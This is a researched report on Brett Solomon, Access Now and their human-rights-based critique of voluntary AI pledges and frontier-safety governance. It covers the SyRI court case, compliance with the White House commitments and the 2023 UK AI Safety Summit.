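# Brett Solomon, Access Now and the dispute between digital-rights and frontier-safety approaches to AI governance

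## Who Brett Solomon and Access Now are, and what the two approaches to AI governance are

Brett Solomon is a human-rights advocate who co-founded the digital-rights organisation Access Now in 2009 and ran it until July 2024. Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, as they apply when people use digital technology. Solomon and Access Now argue that governments should control artificial intelligence (AI) through binding human-rights law, starting from harms that people suffer now, and that company pledges are no substitute. Many AI researchers, some governments and the leading AI companies have focused instead on the gravest harms that the most capable systems might cause or make possible, up to human extinction. Supporters of the two approaches compete for legislators' attention, space on summit agendas and money, although a person can consistently hold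 both views.

### Solomon's career

Solomon came to technology from law and campaigning. He has degrees in arts and law from the University of Sydney and a master's in international law from the University of New South Wales. Access Now's *Brett Solomon (Archived Bio)* lists earlier posts at Amnesty International Australia, Oxfam Australia, the Australian campaigning group GetUp and the global petition network Avaaz.

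In 2009, Iranian protesters who believed that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was stealing the presidential election organised on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, while the government blocked access, censored content and jailed journalists. Access Now began in response, as an emergency team of technologists who helped people get back online and communicate safely. Wikipedia's *Access Now* names Cameran Ashraf, Sina Rabbani and Kim Pham as Brett Solomon's co-founders. Solomon served as executive director and board member for fifteen years. During that time he also founded RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology that first met in Silicon Valley in 2011. Alejandro Mayoral Baños succeeded him in July 2024.

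Since then he has worked mainly on war. In the week he left, Solomon (2024), in *We need digital ceasefires to tackle warfare in the digital age*, proposed that negotiators add a "digital ceasefire" to each traditional one, covering everything from connectivity to censorship. He is now a non-resident senior research fellow at the Human Rights Center of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, where he co-leads an initiative on the idea, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brett Solomon*. *For True Peace, Ceasefires Must Address Digital Warfare, Too*, which he wrote with the centre's director, Betsy Popken, calls for a ban on internet shutdowns and for restraint on cyberattacks and on AI-enabled systems that threaten citizens (Solomon and Popken, 2025). Technology companies and the hackers who fight as proxies would take part in the negotiations, and monitors would use digital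 tools to look for breaches. Solomon and Popken base their case largely on shutdowns, of which warring parties in 11 countries imposed 103 in 2024.

The digital ceasefire remains a proposal. The nearest precedent Solomon and Popken could find was a 2022 agreement in Ethiopia to restore essential services to the Tigray region. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which convened a session on the subject with Access Now, reports that conflict-related shutdowns reached their highest recorded total in 2025. Its *Toward a Digital Ceasefire?* (2026) identifies no ceasefire or peace agreement that deals with the digital side of a conflict. Two of the obstacles it lists are serious: it is often unclear who carried out an attack, and no legal text defines what a ceasefire covers. The idea has support outside Solomon's circle, for example in The Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the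 Digital Age* (2025). Solomon's book on it, *Digital Ceasefire*, is due from Cambridge University Press in early 2027, according to Unsound's *Brett Solomon*.

This work deals with AI that armies already use, for instance to pick targets for airstrikes. The present harms that Solomon emphasizes therefore include deaths.

### Access Now and the origins of its view of AI

Access Now has more than 130 staff on five continents and gets its money from foundations, development agencies, companies and individuals. Its Digital Security Helpline gives activists, journalists and other civil-society groups round-the-clock technical help when someone attacks their accounts, devices or websites. In his farewell memo, *A pathway forward for digital rights*, Solomon (2024) reported that the helpline had worked on almost 20,000 requests between 2013 and mid-2024, and that the organisation had granted more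 than 9.7 million US dollars since 2015 to at least 180 groups in 66 countries. The rest of its work is advocacy, including RightsCon and the #KeepItOn coalition against internet shutdowns.

Three of Access Now's long campaigns bear on AI. The first opposes surveillance in public places, especially by systems that recognise faces and other bodily features. The second opposes commercial spyware, which an attacker secretly installs on a phone to read its contents and track its owner. The third opposes internet shutdowns, in which the authorities cut a population off from the internet or from particular platforms, usually through the companies that run the networks. The coalition had recorded at least 1,500 shutdowns from 2016 to mid-2024. In all three cases, a private firm builds or runs the technology, a government uses it on people who never agreed to it, and, under pressure or for profit,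 the firm breaks whatever promises it has made about human rights.

Access Now has pressed the example of the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor for years. It warned of abuses if Telenor sold its Myanmar business to the M1 Group, which Access Now describes as linked to the military. In September 2026, Access Now announced that Telenor was under investigation for crimes against humanity in Myanmar, which is not a finding of guilt. The investigation comes years after the warnings, and that delay helps to explain why Access Now wants duties that apply before a company acts.

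In the memo, Solomon discusses AI only after data protection, digital identity, biometric surveillance, spyware and shutdowns, and most of his AI examples, such as facial recognition, predictive policing and the monitoring of migrants at borders, come from the same areas. He does not say that the older campaigns formed his view of AI, but the order and the examples make it likely. Access Now has continued this work without him. For example, *Shadowy surveillance*, by Wajd and Rodelli, examines the companies that build and profit from the European Union's surveillance of migration.

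Access Now has also had its own trouble with governments. In 2023 the visa arrangements for RightsCon in Costa Rica failed, and over 300 people could not attend in person, most of them from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other parts of what the organisers call the Global Majority. RightsCon apologised for being ill-prepared. In April 2026, a week before that year's conference was due to open in Zambia, the country's government announced that it had been "postponed". Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) says that a ministry telephoned the organisers to tell them of pressure from Chinese diplomats over Taiwanese participants. It says they later learned through informal channels that they could go ahead only if they moderated some topics and excluded some communities, including the Taiwanese, and that they refused. Zambia's technology minister had said instead that some speakers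 still lacked administrative and security clearance, an explanation that a researcher quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Zambia summit on human rights technology effectively canceled* (2026) called flimsy. Satter's *Advocacy group Access Now says major human rights conference was canceled* (2026) reported that China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the account of Chinese pressure rests on what Access Now says officials told it. RightsCon (2026) scheduled a one-day online summit for September in place of the conference.

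People with this experience see the state as a regulator that might restrain AI companies, but also as very often their customer and sometimes the offender.

### What human-rights law requires, and of whom

Human rights belong to every person, whatever their nationality, sex, religion or other status. Mozilla Foundation's *How AI impacts human rights*, following the United Nations, gives life, liberty, free expression, work and education among its examples. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights set out these rights in 1948, but it is not a treaty. Later treaties, chiefly two covenants of 1966, made them legally binding on the states that ratify them. The first covenant covers civil and political rights, and the second covers economic, social and cultural rights. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, which has ratified only the first, and China, which has ratified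 only the second.

Companies do not sign these treaties and are mostly not bound by them directly. Human-rights law applies to them through national legislation, if their government has passed any. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address this gap by giving states and companies separate roles. States have a duty to protect people against abuses by others, including businesses, through laws, policing and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm and addressing any harm they are involved in, even where the local government neglects its own duty. Both must ensure that victims can obtain a remedy. Solomon makes the same division when he writes that it is the private sector's role to respect human rights but not to regulate.

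Under the Principles, companies should carry out human-rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for their effects on human rights. A firm that wants to sell facial recognition to a police force, for example, would first find out who might suffer, partly by consulting the people on whom the police would use the system. It would then respond by changing the product, attaching conditions to the sale or refusing it. After a sale it would track what happened, and it would publish an account of how it had dealt with the risks. If a firm cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe, which the Principles define by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Due diligence can also cover large or unfamiliar harms.

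The Guiding Principles are hard to enforce. They are not a treaty, and a company that ignores them breaks no law unless a legislature has written the duty into statute, as France did for its largest companies in 2017. A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because it is only a company's public promise about its own conduct, and no regulator or court is responsible for enforcing it.

### The two framings

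A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, program, analyse and plan across many subjects, whereas a facial-recognition system does one thing. Which models count as frontier changes over time, and a frontier model becomes commonplace within a few years. Many of the systems Access Now has dealt with were not frontier models, and some of the dispute comes from people talking about different kinds of systems.

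An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is the best-known person to warn that AI poses such a risk. He left Google in 2023 and began telling governments and the public that the technology might lead to extinction. *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes his campaign. In May 2023, more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

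Supporters of the digital-rights approach think AI governance should start from existing human-rights law, present harms and the people who suffer them. They ask whose rights a system infringes and who must answer for it. They give particular weight to affected communities, meaning the people an AI system is used on or whose lives it changes, as distinct from its makers and buyers.

The frontier-safety framing is the view that AI governance should give priority to severe risks from the most capable models, such as large-scale misuse or loss of human control. Its supporters ask what a model could do, and they want precautions in place before harm occurs. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a commentary from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, compares AI to the internet, whose designers built it without security in mind and whose users now face cyberattacks every day as a result.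 Access Now rejects the catastrophic-risk agenda, which is policy work that puts existential and other very large-scale risks first.

Many people hold parts of both approaches. When the heads of frontier AI companies called for a pause in development in September 2026, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future responded with *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement whose title combines the two. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, whom Access Now lists on its board, signed the 2023 extinction statement, though he wrote at the time that he did not expect extinction. Access Now's board does not set its policy positions, and board members may disagree with them. Amnesty International's *Global companies must act now to ensure responsible artificial intelligence* (2023) was much more critical of the extinction statement, pointing out that some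 signatories were building the technology they warned of. But it recommended that they carry out human-rights due diligence, which a company could apply to a catastrophic risk as well as to a biased hiring tool.

### Solomon's words and Access Now's

The record does not support crediting Solomon with everything Access Now has published about AI. His main text on AI is his farewell memo of July 2024. In it, he argues for controlling AI through human rights instead of "ethics", and he mentions neither the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 nor any risk of extinction from AI. He describes only the climate crisis as "the existential challenge of our generation". The memo is long and covers topics as far ahead as quantum computing, so the omission suggests that extinction from AI was not among his priorities, but it is weak evidence that he thinks the risk is not real.

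Access Now's archived biography of Solomon lists ten items connected with him between October 2021 and July 2024. None of their titles mentions AI, and none of the items dates from between 29 May 2023 and 29 February 2024, when both the extinction statement and the UK summit took place.

*This Week In Cyberspace*, the podcast he presented with the climate activist Nell Schofield, comes closer. In the notes to the last episode of the first season, Schofield and Solomon describe generative AI models that have "the experts spooked" and that five giant companies are releasing "with no safeguards for society". They ask how to avert consequences even more severe than fake news and the breakdown of democracy. This language suggests that they did not find large-scale fears about AI absurd, but the notes represent both presenters, not Solomon alone, and do not mention extinction. The second series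 took up human rights "through the lens of Artificial Intelligence" and opened with the use of AI against LGBTQ+ people. The notes to some twenty episodes from 2023 to 2025 do not mention the UK summit, although the presenters did cover the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a few weeks after it. Solomon does not address the summit or extinction from AI in any interview or newsletter found for this report.

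The explicit criticism comes from Access Now. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the organisation calls for the European Union to regulate AI "on the basis of rights, not risks", without attributing the demand to Solomon. On the same page, it describes the AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, as a missed opportunity for human rights, but Solomon had left seven months earlier. He presumably accepted the positions Access Now published or signed under his leadership, before July 2024, though someone else may have chosen the words. What it has published since is not evidence of his views.

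## The case for binding human-rights law over ethics codes and company pledges

### Solomon's argument

A company's ethics code and a human-rights treaty may promise much the same things, such as fairness and respect for privacy, but they differ in who decides what those promises require. In the farewell memo, Solomon warns policymakers against "being seduced by the subjectivity of ethics" and recommends a framework built through decades of advocacy and court decisions. A company that writes its own code chooses the values, interprets them and judges its own conduct, and nobody outside can make it justify or reverse a decision. Companies did not write the human-rights treaties, courts have ruled on what many of their terms mean, and in much of the world a person can sue a government over them.

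Human-rights law also leaves plenty of room for judgement. A government may limit privacy, for example, if it has a good enough reason, and judges disagree about which reasons are good enough, so the charge of subjectivity is weaker than Solomon suggests. The remaining argument is about procedure. Under human-rights law, someone other than the company decides and gives reasons that others can read, and a higher court can correct the result.

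Solomon next objects in the memo that AI encourages a "maximalist approach" to data collection that is "fundamentally at odds" with data protection. Data-protection law in Europe and many other places rests on minimisation, which means that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and should not reuse the data for something else. AI developers, however, usually get better models from more data, and often cannot tell in advance which data will help. The tension is real but does not affect all systems equally. A model of protein structures needs no personal data, and a developer can strip names and addresses from some collections of text. The objection is strongest against systems built solely to compile facts about identifiable people, which are the ones Access Now has opposed longest.

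Solomon thinks no set of conditions would be enough to make two technologies acceptable. He wants governments to ban biometric surveillance in public spaces and to outlaw the sale, distribution and use of commercial spyware, because their power to target journalists, activists and migrants "cannot be effectively mitigated". Better engineering would not help, because the harm comes from the systems working as their makers intended. If a facial-recognition system misidentifies dark-skinned people more often than others, its makers can try to even out the errors, but a system that made no errors would let the police identify everyone at a demonstration. Police forces reply that they need such tools to find terrorists and missing children, and that a judge's warrant could confine them to those cases. Solomon can reply that several governments bought spyware to use against terrorists and criminals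 and then put it on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians.

Solomon writes that the tech sector "cannot be relied upon to lead a human rights agenda", and that perhaps it was naive to think it could. He calls companies "fair-weather friends" and objects to any protection that depends on their continuing goodwill, but he does not want activists to break with them. He credits technology firms with lawsuits and research against spyware makers, and he recommends looking for cases where rights and profits coincide, as they do when Apple sells phones by advertising privacy. He also wants campaigners to lobby investors, who can make a company listen when civil society cannot.

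### "Rights, not risks"

Access Now had built a programme on these ideas long before the memo. In 2018, advances in machine learning set off what Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* describes as an explosion of "toothless" ethics guidelines. That May, at RightsCon in Toronto, Access Now and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. The declaration sets out what existing rights require, without adding new ones: governments should look for discriminatory effects before adopting a system and throughout its use, companies should carry out human-rights due diligence, and people wronged by a system should have a remedy. The declaration is not binding because it comes from civil society, but its drafters wanted legislators and courts to enforce the human-rights treaties it draws on.

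Access Now's report *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* followed in November 2018. It examines how AI might affect each right in the treaties. Its first recommendation is comprehensive data-protection legislation, on the grounds that such laws can prevent many of the harms. It also calls for open procurement and impact assessments when governments use AI, and for companies to go beyond internal ethics policies.

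Access Now made its best-known demand, that the European Union regulate AI by rights and not by risks, while the EU was preparing its AI Act. The Act sorts systems by level of risk and imposes more duties at the higher levels. Access Now's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* describes this method as "a mere risk mitigation exercise by corporations with a vested interest" in the systems.

The rights-based approach starts from the premise that people have rights whatever the level of risk. If an algorithm rejects a woman for a job because of her sex, she has suffered discrimination whether or not legislators foresaw that kind of algorithm. Under a risk-based law, her protection depends on a list drawn up in advance, and often on the maker's assessment of its own product, which the maker profits from rating as low-risk. Even an honest assessor aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level,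 and so accepts some harm, usually to people who had no say in what was acceptable. Defenders of the rights-based approach would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to use a system that could seriously affect people should first have to show that it is compatible with their rights, and the law should ban uses for which nobody could show this.

The contrast between rights-based and risk-based laws is less sharp than the slogan suggests. Courts weigh privacy against other interests, the UN Guiding Principles rank harms by severity, and a regulator with limited staff has to choose which systems to inspect. The two approaches differ mainly in their defaults. A risk-based law imposes few duties for a system that fits none of its categories, whereas a rights-based law still makes whoever uses that system answerable to the people it affects.

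Europe now has binding rules on AI, but Access Now is unhappy with them. Its 2024 article mentions Israel's signature of a Council of Europe treaty on AI, which opened for signature that September, so the article came out after Solomon had left. Access Now says the AI Act and the treaty contain so many exceptions that they "make a mockery" of any claim to protect rights. It says the Act fails to ban the most dangerous uses, discriminates against migrants and excuses police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. It objects mainly to the treaty's broad exemptions for national security and defence, and to lobbying to leave out private companies. The final text lets each government choose whether to apply the treaty's duties to companies directly or deal with companies by other means.

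Exemptions complicate the case for binding law. Legislators face pressure from security services and industry, and the exemptions they grant tend to cover the police, border guards and armies whose use of AI worries Access Now most. But an exemption from the AI Act does not cancel older obligations. A border agency that the Act excuses from publishing details of a system must still respect the European Convention on Human Rights, and an army must still obey the laws of war.

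Access Now relied on those older obligations in 2026. On 15 June it joined Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals in calling for an immediate halt to the use of AI in the "military kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Three weeks later its policy analyst Franco Giandana Gigena spoke in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026) calls AI "a governable technology" and makes a narrower demand, for a halt to AI tools that facilitate violations of humanitarian and human-rights law. An army could meet that demand and still use AI to choose targets if it could show that the attacks were lawful, which the June signatories would not accept. Giandana Gigena also asked for binding standards on surveillance technology and for enough openness in AI development that poorer countries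 could build their own technical capacity.

### A worked example: the Dutch SyRI case

In the Netherlands, human-rights law stopped SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), an automated system the government used to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Public bodies pooled their records on the residents of a chosen area. The law let them combine 17 categories of data, including work, debts, housing and education. Software compared the records with a risk model, whose contents the government kept secret, and flagged people for possible investigation. The agencies used SyRI in poorer districts and did not notify residents individually.

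For nearly a decade, pilot projects ran without a specific legal basis. Parliament supplied one in 2014 without meaningful debate and despite harsh criticism from the data-protection authority, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. Several of the legislators had trouble remembering their part in it when a newspaper later asked them.

Seven parties, including a Dutch human-rights organisation, sued the state. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A government may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition includes proportionality, which means that the public benefit must justify the intrusion and there must be adequate safeguards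 against abuse.

The Hague District Court (2020) ruled on 5 February that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it, but they found the legislation disproportionate. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020), the court held that the government's interests were not strong enough to justify the breach of privacy. The state weakened its case considerably by refusing to disclose the risk model, because neither the residents nor the court could check how it worked, or whether it in effect singled people out for being poor or having a migrant background. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) notes that the court was not persuaded that the model had to stay secret.

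Human Rights Watch and ESCR-Net write that the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, but the headnote in a Dutch law report, published with a commentary by the legal scholar Egbert Dommering (2020, *Annotatie NJ 2020/386*), records a declaration that the legislation was not binding. The practical effect was the same, since the agencies could not run SyRI without a valid law, and the government did not appeal. The court awarded no compensation to people SyRI had flagged, and parliament remained free to pass a more transparent law for the same purpose.

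The case supports several parts of Solomon's argument. The claimants needed neither a law about AI nor proof that SyRI had made a mistake about a particular person. The government had to justify its system and could not. Solomon writes in the memo that courts are sometimes the only way to hold a government to account, and here parliament and the data-protection authority had both failed to stop the programme. But the judgment came more than five years after the SyRI law, and only because organisations with lawyers took up the case.

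A rule based on how much computation went into training a model would have missed SyRI. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total is a rough measure of the model's likely capability. A server that performed a trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to reach the threshold. Developers of models above it must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. SyRI was not a general-purpose model, and it compared the records of only a few neighbourhoods.

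The threshold was never meant to cover welfare systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so a successor to SyRI would probably be regulated because of its use. The example shows that regulating only the largest models would leave out systems that have already harmed people, but it does not show that compute thresholds are useless.

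### What companies have done with their pledges

Access Now tried working with companies through the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped to found in 2016. The partnership brings firms together with academics and civil-society groups to develop good practice. Access Now resigned in October 2020, while Solomon was executive director. It said that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically, and that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which a body that works by consensus with the companies selling such technology was unlikely to support.

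Three years later, company pledges became a main instrument of American AI policy. On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. These commitments, set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), included having systems tested before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and researching bias and threats to privacy. Nine more companies joined later. Neither Access Now nor Solomon appears to have commented publicly on the pledges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American group with similar aims, welcomed the administration's effort the same day but said that voluntary commitments "are not enough" and that Congress and regulators should impose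 enforceable rules (EPIC, 2023).

The best evidence on compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13.3%.

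Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual company scores average about 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. The highest average, 92.2% for marking AI-generated content, is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models, and many of those got the points for having nothing to mark.

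Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises, and Wang and colleagues show that, well over a year after most of them had signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. The score of 53% does not mean that the companies broke the remaining promises. Apart from one commitment about public reporting, they had not promised to publish evidence, and a firm may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. A high score does not show that a pledge worked either. Every company reported what its models could do, but this also advertises the models, so the companies might have done it without a pledge.

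The pledges were also narrow. The July 2023 version covered only generative models more powerful than any then on the market. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces, immigration authorities and armies, signed that September and scored 36.7%, but even a perfect score would have been little evidence of how its customers treat the people in their databases. A private firm could have built a system like SyRI without breaking any of the pledges.

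Companies can also withdraw a promise. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list. Its new principles still refer to international law and human rights, and its executives cited global competition over AI as one reason for the change. Google broke no law and needed nobody's permission. This is stronger evidence for Access Now's case than low scores, because it does not depend on what a company failed to publish.

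People outside the digital-rights movement later made a similar complaint. In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating international safety pledges by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without details of its safety testing. PauseAI UK, an activist group concerned mainly with catastrophic risks, organised the letter, and the digital-rights campaigner Beeban Kidron was among the signatories. Google DeepMind replied that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside experts, but said the institute received it only after the release. The parliamentarians could ask the company to clarify its commitment but had no power to make it do more.

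The newest American pledges are somewhat firmer. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. In December the companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they are to hire the auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

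The accord's outside auditors and deadlines address some of the criticism of the 2023 pledges, which were vague and unmonitored. But the accord is still voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and journalists' accounts of the process include no role for affected communities. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that some companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them.

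### Whether pledges prepare the way for law

The main defence of voluntary commitments is that governments can get them quickly. The White House called in the heads of four AI companies in May 2023 and had its pledges by July. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament did not approve it until March 2024. Wang and colleagues criticise the pledges but acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and think about more than their legal exposure, and that such measures can apply across countries with different legal systems.

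The Biden administration presented the companies' pledges as a first step, to be followed by an executive order and legislation. Biden issued the order in October 2023, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and Congress passed no comprehensive AI law during Biden's term. Nobody revoked the pledges, so they outlasted the binding order. This weakens the argument that law is more durable, although a pledge that nobody monitors can remain in place with little effect.

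California is a better example for defenders of voluntary pledges. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. A state law of September 2025 made such frameworks compulsory for the largest frontier developers, with fines for violations. Legislators could write that duty more easily because several companies had already shown they could meet it. Access Now's own approach has a similar history, since France's due-diligence law grew out of the non-binding UN Guiding Principles.

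A pledge can also take the place of a law if politicians act as if it has solved the problem. The 2026 accord leaves this possibility open, as it states that codifying its steps over time may "make sense". On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

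## The criticism of the catastrophic-risk agenda and of the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit

### Generative AI and the warnings of 2023

In May 2023, the month of the extinction statement, Access Now published *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights*, an explainer on systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other media. Access Now said that systems such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, were nowhere near superintelligent and that there was "no danger of them seizing power and eliminating humanity". It compared them to a phone's auto-complete function, which predicts a plausible next word without understanding it. When its staff asked ChatGPT for the organisation's most relevant publications on AI, ChatGPT listed five titles, only one of which was real.

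Access Now was describing the systems of 2023, and its view of them was closer to that of the people it criticised than its tone suggests. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the UK summit, told MPs in November 2023 that the risk of misuse from existing models was relatively low, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He was worried about later models. But Access Now also dismissed the idea that AI could become powerful enough to wipe out humanity, writing that researchers such as Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had been quick to "debunk" it. The explainer does not give their arguments, and the mistakes of a 2023 chatbot are weak evidence of what later models could do.

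Access Now, where Solomon was then executive director, wanted attention for harms that AI was already causing. It listed the surveillance of workers, fraud detectors that accuse innocent benefit claimants, cheap automated translation that puts refugees at risk, and discriminatory policing. Most of these problems predate ChatGPT, but Access Now expected generative AI to add to them, mainly by making disinformation cheaper and more convincing. It also objected to the low pay of the people who label toxic material for AI companies. It did not ask for a ban on generative models.

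The following month, AI dominated RightsCon in Costa Rica, where dozens of panels and speakers discussed its harms and how to regulate it, Context reported. Courtney Radsch, of the law school at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that AI was strengthening the big technology companies and, because it depends on data, turning more of life into data. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told the opening ceremony that human-rights standards should lead the technology, though saying so did not commit Google to anything. Context picked out five main themes, and extinction was not among them. Some participants may still have raised the subject, but it evidently did not divide the conference.

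### The summit at Bletchley Park and the open letter

The UK's Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets out a deliberately narrow focus on frontier models and two kinds of risk: misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials thought that existing international processes and national governments could best deal with misinformation, discrimination and mass automation.

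Sunak (2023) gave the reasoning in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, a week before the summit. He called loss of control an extreme and very unlikely case and said nobody needed to lose sleep over it. But he thought leaders had a responsibility to act because the consequences would be so serious and so many developers had warned of them. He did not propose legislation, and asked how ministers could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute that would test models for the government.

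The UK government published a guest list with 46 academic and civil-society bodies and 40 from industry. Half of the industry guests had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Several prominent critics of the industry were on the list, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. Groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, were also on it. Many of the other non-industry guests were universities. The list included Palantir but not Access Now, Amnesty International or the trade unions.

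Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer who had led the Trades Union Congress (TUC), asked the government whether it planned to invite a TUC representative to the summit. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that the summit was not about workers' rights and thanked the unions for their engagement, but did not answer her question (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2023).

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak calling it "a missed opportunity". The TUC coordinated the letter with two British campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The TUC names Access Now, which Solomon then led, among the signatories, along with Amnesty International, Privacy International and the main American and European union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*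 also lists two signatories who had advised the government on AI: Tabitha Goldstaub, the former chair of its AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

The signatories complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that its involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". The guest list largely supports this complaint. The trade body techUK, the Alan Turing Institute and two learned societies hosted the four official events that the government organised before the summit, but none of them represents people dismissed by an algorithm or put under police surveillance.

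The letter's description of the summit as "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks is less accurate. Half of the announced focus was loss of control, and the other half was misuse, including cyberattacks that criminals could carry out without superintelligent AI. The signatories were right, though, that the harms they listed instead were already happening: dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

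They also objected that the companies building frontier systems now sought "to shape the rules". On the second day, Sunak brought together a small group of friendly governments and nine developers, who agreed to let governments test their next models before release. Clifford conceded to MPs that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Amba Kak, executive director of AI Now, attended that day and described herself as one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room" (Kak, in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*). Sunak shared some of this concern and had said that companies should not be "marking their own homework". His remedy was state testing with the companies' consent, which let the government learn more about the models but gave it no power to stop a release.

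Although Access Now signed the letter, it does not mention human rights or ask for legislation. Its main demand is that the communities most exposed to harm should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, likewise objects mainly to "narrow interests" dominating AI policy. The letter may omit human rights and legislation because the signatories needed wording that unions, consumer groups and computer scientists could all accept.

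After listing present harms, the letter states that tackling them "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". The signatories did not explain how, but some summit participants did.

### The communiqué from civil-society guests

On the first day of the summit, twelve of the civil-society participants issued their own statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group. Access Now was not a guest at the summit and did not sign. AI Now signed both documents, which overlap in substance, but the communiqué is much closer to Access Now's usual programme. Its signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws first and then add new ones, with independent testing, redress for victims, such as compensation, and regulatory penalties. They wrote that experience had shown that enforceable rules work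 better than voluntary measures.

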